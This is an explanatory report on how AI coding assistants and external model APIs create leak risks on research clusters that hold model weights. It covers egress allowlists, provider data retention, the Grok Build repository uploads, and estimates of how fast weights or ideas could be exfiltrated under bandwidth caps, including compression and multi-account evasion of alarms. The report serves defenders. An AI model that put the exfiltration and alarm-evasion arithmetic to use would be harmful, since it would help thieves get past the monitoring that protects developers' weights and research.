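# AI coding assistants and external model APIs in research environments that hold model weights

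## Why is a coding assistant a security question on a cluster that holds model weights?

A coding assistant is a tool that uses a language model to suggest, explain or write code. The best-known ones send code and other material over the internet to a company that runs the model and returns its answer. For most software firms this is an ordinary supplier relationship. At a company that builds advanced AI models it is also a security question, because researchers there write code on computers that can reach the company's most valuable files (the weights of unreleased models), and because the network around those computers lets very little traffic out.

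Little is public about how the leading developers connect AI tools to the machines that hold their model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an outline of the controls around their weights and, separately, figures on how much of their staff's work goes through AI tools. Outsiders have to infer how the tools connect to those machines from published recommendations and from university clusters, whose operators document their practice more openly.

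### Model weights and checkpoints

A language model is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short description of how to combine them, called the architecture. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and anyone who copies the resulting weights can run the model.

Training a large model can take months, and machines fail along the way, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights, usually with other data it needs to resume. A checkpoint from late in a run may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model, and a single project can leave many checkpoints in storage.

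The research organisation RAND (2024) focused its study of AI security on weights because they are the product of the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which newer models have long since exceeded. A thief avoids that expense and, by RAND's estimate, needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief can also run the model without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to its customers, so RAND treats theft as a possible national security issue as well as a commercial one. It counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that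 was among the most capable of its day.

A research cluster holds model weights, model architectures and algorithmic insights, which are techniques or design know-how that improve AI systems. RAND assumed that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and their size makes a stolen copy easier to notice on its way out. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out, and so are many algorithmic insights, which often fit in a few lines of code or text.

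### The cluster and its outbound traffic

Model weights are files that must be decrypted and deployed before anyone can use them, and developing new models means placing them on research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's May 2024 post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. A researcher may want to fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of data), test it, or inspect its internal activity. The code for each of these jobs loads the weights into memory or calls another program that does. RAND lists the research environment among five settings where weights need protection, along with training, internal use, public services and installations at other organisations. Only its less strict benchmarks allow researchers to copy weights to a separate server to work on them.

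The University of Southern California's two clusters, Discovery and Endeavour, have the usual layout. Thousands of people share the same file systems and a handful of login nodes, as USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* describes. A researcher connects from a laptop to a login node, a shared machine meant for editing files and preparing work, not for heavy computation. To run heavy computation, the researcher writes a short script that names the program and the hardware it needs, and submits it to a job scheduler, in this case Slurm. The scheduler holds the job in a queue until enough compute nodes are free. For AI work, these are machines full of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic of training. The job reads code, data and checkpoints from shared storage, and writes logs and new checkpoints back to it.

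A frontier developer's cluster is larger and may use other software, but it has the same basic parts. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is one of the few public descriptions of such a cluster. OpenAI runs its research environment on Microsoft's Azure cloud, schedules work with Kubernetes, and has researchers connect through a virtual private network. More than one person must approve access to storage that contains weights, and the permission expires after a set time.

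The weight-holding environment is the part of a cluster where jobs or people can reach protected weights. Its boundary depends on access and does not always follow the boundary between machines. If only one of two otherwise identical login nodes can read the checkpoint directory, only that node is inside the environment.

Protected environments usually block outbound traffic, called egress, by default. OpenAI's network denies every outbound connection unless the company has put the destination on an allowlist. Where it can, the company reaches cloud services over private links, which keeps the list short. In its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic named egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can flow out, as well as controls on the software on staff computers and a requirement that two people authorise sensitive actions.

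These controls hinder research, as OpenAI acknowledged from the start. In its 2024 description, the company stressed that researchers need enough access to be productive, and it allowed exceptions where other controls compensate. Two years later, it tightened its restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face by pausing frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It reviewed each workload before letting it resume, and a significant number were still paused in August 2026. OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

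On a network that allows connections only to listed destinations, a coding assistant that uses an externally hosted model won't work until someone decides to add its provider's address to the allowlist. An ordinary allowlist entry approves the destination without restricting what is sent there.

### Completion, chat and agents

Coding assistants come in three broad kinds. A completion tool uses the surrounding code to suggest the next few lines as the programmer types. A chat tool answers questions and, in its simplest form, receives only what the user pastes into it. A coding agent works through a task over many steps, reading files and running commands.

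*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conversational tools, where a person asks and a model responds, from agentic ones, to which a person delegates work, but notes that the line is blurred in practice. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of turns in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used at least one external tool, as did 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT. The difference matters for security mostly because it affects who selects what the model reads. Someone who pastes an error message into a chat window has at least looked at it, whereas an agent opens whichever files seem relevant to the task, and the researcher may never read them.

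It also matters where the assistant runs. An assistant has two parts, a client program and a model, which can run in different places. When someone is "running Claude Code on the cluster" at USC, only the client runs on a login or compute node, under the researcher's own account. The model runs in the provider's cloud. The model generates one step, such as reading a file or running a test, and the client carries it out on the node and sends back the result. This repeats until the task is done. Everything sent to the model with a request, including instructions, file contents and command output, is called the context. The provider's service is an external model API, which is a service that lets people use another organisation's model over a network.

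If the client runs on a laptop with no access to the cluster's storage, it can send only data that is already on the laptop or that the user copies to it. If the model runs on the organisation's own protected hardware, the context doesn't have to leave the organisation. An agent on a cluster node still acts with its user's permissions, however, so hosting the model internally doesn't limit what the agent can do.

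### What researchers came to expect between 2024 and late 2026

In 2024 a developer could have kept assistants off its research cluster without asking much of its staff. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that AI generated 25% of the company's new code in 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The rise was steeper at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code (code accepted into the company's main codebase) before February 2025, when the agent Claude Code first appeared, and more than 80% in May 2026.

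Such percentages depend heavily on what the company counts. In autumn 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code there, then clarified that this was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gave an outside estimate nearer 50% of merged lines across the whole company. Anthropic's later figure of 80% covers only lines merged to production; its leaders have given 90% or more for a count that includes scripts and experimental code. The wider count is probably more relevant to a research cluster, where much of the code is experimental and never reaches a product. The trend does not depend on the measure used. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by January 2026 the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, had not written any code himself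 for more than two months.

OpenAI's figures measure the volume of text its models produce for staff, and they show a move from chat to agents. Codex was released as a command-line tool in April 2025, and through that August it accounted for under 10% of the average OpenAI worker's tokens. By June 2026 it produced 99.8% of the output that staff generated across Codex and ChatGPT. Use of the two tools grew fastest in the research department. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that median use there was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. OpenAI places no limits on internal use, so its figures are close to an upper bound on workplace use. Johnston and colleagues found a Codex share of 63.3% among outside organisations.

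Programmers elsewhere have made the same shift, and new recruits bring those habits with them. Anthropic puts the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week per user. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, agents started 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

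Most of the figures from developers cover staff who use their own employer's models, such as Google's engineers with Gemini and OpenAI's with Codex. Their prompts may still leave the research cluster for servers elsewhere in the company, but they do not go to a competitor. Security is harder when an organisation holds valuable weights but its researchers prefer another company's assistant, either because the organisation has no strong coding model or because a rival's is better. Even Google seems to have faced a version of this problem. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* cites a Business Insider report that some employees of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, are allowed to use Anthropic's Claude Code. That permission does not necessarily extend to machines that can reach Gemini's weights.

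### A failed training job

Suppose a researcher submits a job that fine-tunes an unreleased model on several hundred GPUs. The job loads a protected checkpoint, runs for forty minutes and fails. The log in shared storage contains thousands of lines of error messages, mixed with file paths, settings and fragments of the training code. The cause could be the researcher's code, a library that someone upgraded the night before, or a single faulty machine. The researcher wants to open an agent on the login node, give it the code and the log, and ask what went wrong.

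This kind of request is now ordinary. Johnston and colleagues list debugging among the typical tasks for Codex, and Anthropic has described a larger incident of the same type. A routine upgrade there began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's own model, a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude tried one environment setting after another on the running jobs, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix.

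With an outside company's model, the same request requires an exception to the egress rules. The training code and log would go to another firm, perhaps a competitor of the researcher's employer, and the code may contain the method the experiment is testing. The client would also run commands under an account that can read the checkpoint. The researcher does not want to send weights anywhere, and a typical request would not include them, but the security team still has to decide what to permit for every researcher and every failed job.

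The organisation has three main options. It can ban external assistants from the environment that holds the weights, so that no prompts go from there to another company's model. It can send all requests to external models through a gateway, a proxy it runs that checks who is making each request and can filter, limit and log the traffic. Or it can provide an internal assistant whose model runs on the organisation's own protected hardware.

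## What leaves the cluster when a researcher uses an external assistant?

Suppose the security team has let the login node reach an outside provider, and the researcher whose fine-tuning job failed starts an agent in the project directory to find out why. The data that leaves the cluster depends mostly on which files the agent opens, but also on client features that have little to do with the question, such as indexing and error reporting.

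### One request, step by step

The client adds a good deal of text to the researcher's question before sending it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the contents of the first request from OpenAI's Codex in order: general instructions for the model, definitions of the tools the model may call (such as a shell for running commands), a description of the agent's permissions, any standing instructions that the user or the project keeps in files, the current working directory, and the question. The directory in Bolin's example includes Bolin's user name, so even the first request discloses a name and a file path. On a research cluster, the path might also contain the code name of an unreleased model.

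The client sends all this over TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. TLS stops anyone on the network from reading the request in transit, but the provider decrypts it on arrival because the model has to process the text. The provider then returns either an answer or a tool call, such as a command that prints the last 200 lines of the log. Each tool call adds its output to the conversation and starts another round between client and model, and one question can lead to hundreds of rounds.

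For the failed job, the agent would probably read the end of the log first, then the training script and its configuration file. It might then list the installed libraries and open shared code that the script imports. Every result goes to the provider. USC CARC tells its users that the client uploads only the context for each step, not their whole project. This limits what is sent, but the model determines what context each step needs.

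Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant (since renamed Grok Build), sends more data automatically. According to Cursor's *安全* ("Security"), as of April 2026 the editor made a request at every keystroke to offer completions, and made others in the background to gather context or look for bugs. A typical request included recently viewed files, the conversation so far and pieces of code that seemed relevant. Even when the customer supplied its own OpenAI key, requests went first to Cursor's servers, which assembled the final prompt and forwarded it to a model provider.

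Cursor named ten outside companies that see customers' code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It might send background or summarising tasks to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google regardless of which model the user had picked, unless the customer had blocked those companies' models. An AI developer willing to share code with only one of these rivals would therefore have had to block the others' models.

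### What the code and logs of a training run disclose

No provider publishes a breakdown of what AI researchers' prompts contain. The usual contents of a training repository and its logs still give a fair idea of what an agent would send while debugging:

- Hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before a run, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers. A configuration file often holds all of them, and many training programs print them at the top of the log.
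- Architecture code. A crash inside the model leads an agent straight to it.
- Data recipes, meaning which datasets went into training, in what proportions and after what filtering.
- Internal hostnames. When a job runs on hundreds of machines, its error messages name the ones that failed.
- File paths, which show where the organisation keeps its checkpoints and often name the project.
- Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens. Some sit in settings files, and some programs print them to the log when they crash.

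A competitor would want the hyperparameters, architecture code and data recipes. Hostnames, paths and credentials are more useful to an intruder, because they could reveal where the checkpoints are and perhaps how to log in. A researcher who is asking about an error message has little reason to think about either kind of information.

### How much text a task sends

A worked example gives a sense of the volume. Its inputs are assumptions, not measurements: the task takes 20 turns (here, one turn is one request to the model), the context grows evenly from 10,000 tokens in the first request to 100,000 in the last, and each token takes up 4 bytes. If the client resends the whole history every time, the average request holds 55,000 tokens, and the total is

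20 × 55,000 × 4 bytes = 4.4 million bytes, or about 4.4 MB.

The last request contains all the earlier text, so the distinct text is only 100,000 tokens × 4 bytes per token, or about 0.4 MB. The client sends the first 10,000 tokens 20 times.

The assumed starting size is at least realistic. An independent researcher who publishes as cereblab intercepted the traffic of Grok Build, xAI's command-line coding agent (not the editor that now has the same name). *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) reports five requests to the model in one session, totaling 192 KB. That is roughly 40 KB each, or about 10,000 tokens at 4 bytes per token. The growth to 100,000 tokens is more arbitrary. Real agents also shorten their history from time to time. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, for example, the client replaces it with a condensed version, and the requests become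 smaller again.

At the start of 2026 it was safe to assume that clients resend the full history, but this is no longer always true. In January, Bolin wrote that Codex sent everything each time, partly so that OpenAI would not need to store conversations for customers who had forbidden it. Three months later OpenAI had changed the design. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes a connection that stays open while OpenAI's server holds the earlier conversation in memory, so the client sends only what is new. Most of Codex's traffic to that API quickly moved to this type of connection. xAI's *WebSocket Mode* describes a similar option.

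By default, each request to Anthropic's main API must still include the full conversation history. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a beta feature, message threads, that keeps the conversation on the server so that later requests carry only new messages.

With incremental sending, the example task would upload at most about 0.4 MB. The actual figure would be somewhat lower because the client no longer sends back the model's earlier output. If the server loses its copy and has not stored the conversation, the client has to resend the history.

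The provider ends up with the same information either way, but two identical tasks can differ elevenfold in traffic, which complicates detecting leaks by counting bytes. Both totals are tiny compared with the size of a set of frontier weights.

### Indexing, telemetry and crash reports

A client may open connections other than its requests to the model. Some tools also build a searchable index of the code so the assistant can find relevant passages quickly. According to the April 2026 description, Cursor's index was on by default, though users could switch it off. The editor computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of every file in the open folder, checked for changes every ten minutes and uploaded the files that had changed. Cursor's servers cut each file into chunks and converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For customers in Privacy Mode, the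 servers kept scrambled file paths and the embeddings but no readable code. In a Git repository, they also recorded scrambled file names and the identifiers of past changes, but not the contents of those changes.

Embeddings do not reliably hide the text they encode. An earlier version of Cursor's description reminded Willison (2025) of research in which embeddings revealed almost as much as the original text. Cursor thinks recovering code from embeddings would be fairly hard in its system, but concedes that someone who broke into the database could learn things about the indexed code. Users can list files to exclude from indexing and requests, but Cursor promises only its best effort to keep those files out.

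Claude Code also sends data through several smaller channels. The table gives their defaults for customers who connect directly to Anthropic, based on a May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data usage*.

| Connection | What it carries | Default | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model requests | Prompts, file contents, command output | On | None, the tool needs them |
| Usage metrics | Speed, reliability and usage patterns | On | Yes |
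| Error reports to Sentry, an outside company | Operational errors | On | Yes |
| Feedback command | The full conversation, including code | Sends only when a user runs it | Yes |
| Session survey | A rating, plus the transcript if the user agrees | On | Yes |
| Web-fetch check | The hostname of a site the agent wants to open | On | Yes, a separate one |

Anthropic says the metrics contain no code or file paths. It doesn't say the same about the error reports, so a cautious administrator would turn those off first. One setting disables all the optional traffic except the web-fetch check. That check compares hostnames with a list of unsafe sites, so an agent that tried to open a page on an internal server would send the server's name to Anthropic. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, metrics, error reports and the feedback command are off by default,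 but the surveys and the web-fetch check stay on.

A researcher who uses the feedback command to complain about a bad answer sends Anthropic the whole conversation, which Anthropic keeps for five years. If a user agrees to share a transcript after a survey, the client removes keys and tokens that match known patterns before uploading it, but leaves source code unchanged. Anthropic keeps that transcript for up to six months.

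By default, Claude Code also saves a readable text copy of each session in the user's home directory for 30 days. On a cluster, the home directory is often on shared storage, where file permissions determine who else can read the saved sessions.

### The Grok Build uploads

The descriptions of settings above rely on what the companies say their tools do. In July 2026, cereblab checked one of these tools, Grok Build, by routing its traffic through a proxy that decrypted and recorded it. Cereblab found that the tool was copying entire repositories to a Google Cloud storage bucket run by xAI, over a second channel unrelated to answering questions.

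In one test, cereblab planted a file containing a unique marker in a repository and told Grok Build to reply "OK" without opening any files. Grok Build uploaded the repository anyway. cereblab used the intercepted upload to reconstruct the project, including the unopened file and the full history of changes, and then got the same result with a second repository. In a separate session with 12 GB of random files, model requests totaled 192 KB, while the storage channel carried 5.1 GiB before cereblab stopped recording.

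Grok Build also sent a settings file containing fake passwords, unaltered, after the agent read it. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not affect the repository uploads, because it controlled training, not transmission. According to cereblab, the recordings prove that xAI received and stored the files, but not that it trained on them. cereblab did not test whether the tool uploaded files that Git was configured to ignore.

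Uploading the history of changes is particularly risky for credentials, because a password committed by mistake and deleted the next day remains in the history and would have been included in the upload (The Hacker News, 2026). *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) cites one user's account of starting the tool in a home directory and seeing it upload a password database and SSH keys (the files that let a person log in to other machines). On a research cluster, such keys may give access to the machines that hold the checkpoints.

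xAI stopped the uploads within days by changing a setting on its servers. The version on users' machines stayed the same, and a later version still contained the upload code, so the company could turn the feature back on without an update. xAI said that it had never kept code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements, and Musk promised to delete everything that users had uploaded. As Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted, customers had no clear way to verify the deletion.

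Grok Build seems to have been unusual, since Claude Code and Codex uploaded no copy of the repository in cereblab's comparison. The case still weakens any approval based only on a vendor's description, because a tool that passed inspection one week could behave differently the next without anyone installing anything.

### What the provider may keep

Contracts and account settings govern what the provider does with a prompt after receiving it. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise business customers that they will not train models on prompts or code unless the customer opts in. But a researcher who signs in to Claude Code with a personal Free, Pro or Max subscription comes under Anthropic's consumer terms. If the training option is on, Anthropic may use the sessions to train new models and keeps the data for five years, instead of the 30 days that apply when it is off.

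A provider that promises not to train on customer data may still keep it. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The API that Codex uses also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer or the client program turns this off.

Anthropic's documents are harder to reconcile. Its May 2026 page on Claude Code lists a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial customers. But according to the December version of Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the API does not keep conversations by default, except those with the company's most capable models. A customer would do well to get the retention terms written into its contract.

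The strictest arrangement on offer is zero data retention, a contractual promise that the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. Neither company gives it automatically. Customers must apply, and at Anthropic each new organisation under the same account needs separate approval. The promise has exceptions too:

- It covers only some features. Batch jobs, uploaded files and code that runs on the provider's machines fall outside it at both companies.
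- Anthropic may keep a session for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as a possible violation, and both companies keep data when the law requires it.
- Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that check prompts for misuse, even when it discards the prompts.
- OpenAI may hold encrypted intermediate results of the model's calculations for up to 24 hours, which lets it process repeated text faster.
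- OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for particular models and customers after notifying them in writing.

Most of these exceptions would rarely affect a debugging session, but the one for flagged content might at an AI developer. Researchers who study how models help with cyberattacks or resist safety training will have code and logs full of the material that misuse classifiers are designed to flag. After a false alarm, the provider would keep a copy of the research that the developer most wants to protect. No published figures show how often this happens.

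The exception for legal demands applied in 2025, when the New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that it was deleting conversations that might be evidence. On 13 May, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September, and the court formally ended the order in October, but the company still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

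For more than four months, ordinary API customers could not rely on OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion, and their contracts could not have prevented this. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of their traffic to preserve. The episode is good evidence that zero data retention is worth having. It is weaker evidence that a court could never order OpenAI to keep these customers' data, since the publishers were looking for copied articles in chatbot conversations and had little interest in corporate API traffic.

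From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days' retention of conversations with its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers with zero-data-retention agreements. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records every exception. Customers could keep their old terms by staying with weaker models, but few researchers would choose a weaker coding assistant.

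Both companies have since looked for ways to monitor traffic without storing it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a system in which customers store the conversations on infrastructure they control. OpenAI's software scans them there for suspicious patterns and reports only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar plan in which alerts go to the customer's staff. Eligible customers got zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 while they waited for it, and by December Anthropic's documentation listed the new arrangement as a way to use its covered models.

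For a developer whose research environment holds model weights, these designs would remove much of the risk from stored copies, including copies that a court might order a provider to keep. They do not reduce the risk while the assistant is in use, because the provider's machines still have to process every prompt, and its automated systems would be analysing weeks of a competitor's research traffic for signs of misuse.

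## Could the weights themselves leave this way, or mainly code and ideas?

Ordinary use of a coding assistant sends out code and ideas, not weights. At most, a log might contain a few parameter values, which are probably worthless to a thief. RAND was unsure whether even 1% of a model's weights would be useful. The weights could leave over the same connection only if someone, such as a dishonest employee or an intruder using a researcher's account, deliberately sent them, and their size would make this slow. A researcher can send out a new training method in a single request, perhaps without ever noticing.

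### Weights, insights and credentials

A research cluster can lose weights, algorithmic insights, or credentials that give access to either. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of weights, compares the value of stolen weights and stolen insights. Stolen weights are useful at once, whereas an insight produces nothing by itself but can improve every model the recipient trains from then on. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. A rival who learned of this method before publication could have made all its own models much more usable.

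A recipient needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to exploit an insight. Most thieves lack these, although they could sell the insight to someone who has them. Several of the companies that sell leading coding assistants have all three, because they train frontier models themselves. An AI developer that uses a rival's assistant therefore sends its code to one of the few organisations that could exploit what it reveals. A provider that searched prompts for research ideas would probably breach its contract, but the customer would have little chance of finding out.

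Credentials matter because of the access they give. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with a few days and $1,000, could exploit exposed credentials. The study cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub contain an unprotected password or key.

The harm a leaked credential can do depends on what other safeguards are in place. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the key let them use several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. They did not get any weights. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

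Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several controls that make stolen credentials less useful. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, only approved devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. An organisation can also cancel a leaked key once it discovers the leak, which it cannot do with a leaked idea.

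In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat that let attackers extract source code and Amazon cloud keys from private repositories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as an example of leakage through code assistants. This demonstrated attack shows that source code and keys are the easiest things to take, because they are small and coding assistants routinely read them.

### Why size does not protect an idea

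The argument for using the size of model weights as a defence goes back at least to 2024, when Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* pointed out that weights are very large files, unlike emails or source code. A developer could therefore make them hard to steal, even for an attacker who had broken in, by limiting how much data its servers upload.

Insights lack this protection, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a natural "size defense". They found little relation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Many valuable insights can pass through low-bandwidth channels, such as a short conversation, a glimpse of a screen or a few written lines. For example, the attention mechanism behind modern language models is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

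Some of the study's other examples are even shorter, such as the finding that, for a fixed amount of computing power, developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. It takes one sentence to state, but it changed how companies spent their training budgets. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in method halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

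If a new training method takes 200 lines of code, at 40 bytes a line, it occupies 8,000 bytes, a fifth of the 40 KB assumed earlier for the first request of a debugging task. Some insights are much larger, such as a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines. But even 50,000 lines would come to only 2 MB, less than the total traffic of one 20-turn task.

An idea can fit in 8,000 bytes, and any limit on outgoing data low enough to block that would make the assistant unusable. To protect ideas, an organisation has to control which files the assistant can read and who receives its requests.

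The assistant is one of many ways an insight can leak, and perhaps not the most important. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes of attack, and the experts at their workshop worried most about people: employees who talk too freely at conferences, recruits planted by a foreign government, and staff who leave for a competitor. A company whose researchers often move to rivals will lose some ideas whatever it does about assistants. But an agent can send the exact code and settings, along with the log of how well they worked, while a departing employee takes what they remember.

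### How long a terabyte would take

Limits on outbound traffic protect weights regardless of how an attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. Whether such a limit is practical depends on how the size of the model compares with the traffic that assistants need.

The following estimate rests on assumptions, not measurements:

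- The model has a trillion parameters and uses one byte for each, so its weights take up 1 TB, or 1,000,000 MB.
- A researcher gives an agent 25 tasks a day, every day of the year. At 4.4 MB per task, the figure from the worked example above, that makes 110 MB a day.
- A thief sends weights at the same rate as this normal traffic, without compressing them.

At one researcher's rate, sending the whole model would take

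1,000,000 MB ÷ 110 MB per day ≈ 9,100 days, or about 25 years.

At the combined rate of 1,000 such researchers, it would take about 9 days. If the client sends only new text instead of repeating the whole conversation, each task uploads about 0.4 MB and each researcher about 10 MB a day.

| Daily traffic per researcher | Time to send 1 TB at one researcher's rate | At the rate of 1,000 researchers |
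|---|---|---|
| 110 MB (history resent each time) | About 25 years | About 9 days |
| 10 MB (new text only) | About 270 years | 100 days |

A model would be obsolete long before a 25-year theft of its weights finished, so a theft that slow is no threat, but one that takes nine days is serious unless someone notices it. If the security team has a 1% chance of detecting the theft on any given day, the thief has a 91% chance of getting through nine days unnoticed, but less than a 3% chance of getting through a year.

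These figures favour limiting each user's traffic over limiting the organisation's total. If each account may send twice its normal traffic, or 220 MB a day, a thief would need more than 12 years to send 1 TB from one account, or about 15 months from ten. The protection weakens as accounts are added, so RAND paired its suggested quotas with a hard limit on how many people receive one, for example 50.

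An alarm on total volume is much weaker. The 1,000 researchers together send 110 GB on a normal day. Traffic rises before deadlines, so the security team might set the alarm at 20% above normal to avoid constant false warnings. Someone could then send an extra 22 GB a day without setting it off, which adds up to 1 TB in about 45 days. If all the extra traffic came from one account, that account would be sending 200 times its usual amount, which even a crude per-user alarm would catch.

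This problem is harder for companies that serve the public. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI's models produce 1 TB of text a day, about the size of a frontier model. A cap high enough to allow all that text would delay a thief by only a day. However, a thief who used the entire allowance would leave no room for customers' answers, and the failure would be obvious almost immediately. How much a thief could take therefore depends on how far the cap exceeds normal traffic and how quickly staff react. A research cluster sends much less text than a public service, so it can have a far lower cap.

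### Smaller and compressed models

The times in the table are proportional to the model's size. A model with 100 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 100 GB. Sending it would take about two and a half years at one researcher's rate of 110 MB a day, or 22 hours at the combined rate of 1,000 researchers.

Compression has a similar effect on larger models. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed small models at least sixteenfold with little loss of performance, and estimated that this could shorten a theft from months to days. Frontier models may not compress as well, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that.

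In 2024, RAND had already advised defenders to assume that a thief needs only four bits for each weight, and that part of a model might be dangerous without the rest. It therefore recommended setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. Under that rule, a security team should treat the 1 TB model as 100 GB at most. The limit of 220 MB per account would then delay a thief with one account for about 15 months, and a thief with ten accounts for about six weeks. RAND also warned that the whole approach may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

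The largest models give defenders more time. Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in February 2026, so 1 TB is probably too low for its best models, and sending them would take several times longer than the table shows.

### Can an assistant work under a strict limit?

RAND's recommended limits are much tighter than 220 MB a day. Where researchers can run any code on the weights, it suggested keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model. One researcher whose assistant resends its history would use up the year's allowance in three months, and 1,000 such researchers would do so in a little over two hours.

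RAND also gave two more concrete examples, a server whose output is limited to 400 KB an hour and a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher. At 400 KB an hour, a 4.4 MB task would spend 11 hours waiting for the network, but only about one hour if the client sent only new text. The 4.4 MB tasks would use up the monthly quota in nine days, while sending only new text would use less than a third of it over the month. A change in how the client sends its history, made for reasons other than security, could therefore determine whether an assistant fits within the quota.

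The quota does not fit well with the 1% rule, though. Fifty researchers who each used 1 GB a month would send out 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model. To follow both, a security team would have to approve very few people or be protecting a much larger model.

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. For coding assistants, whether a limit is practical depends mostly on the number of users. A few dozen researchers with efficient clients could work under a limit that still meaningfully protects the weights. A department of 1,000 could do so only if the organisation kept most of their assistants off machines that can reach the weights.

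Compression can also help the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text generally compresses much further than weights do, so a developer that compresses its legitimate text can set a stricter limit on outgoing data. The paper discusses models' answers to users, but code and logs are also text, and often repetitive. An organisation could compress requests inside the protected network and count the compressed bytes, although something outside the network would have to decompress them before the model could read them.

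### What developers have said about their limits

Anthropic has published the most about limiting outbound bandwidth. Its May 2025 ASL-3 safeguards include egress bandwidth controls, which it called "preliminary". In its announcement, Anthropic gave the same reason for these controls as Redwood Research had given for upload limits, and added that security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

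The limits were not yet as tight as Anthropic wanted. Its full report described them as more experimental than its other controls, most of which follow established practice elsewhere. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It also thought it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, and saw the limits as a step in that direction. Setting the limits had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it first had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

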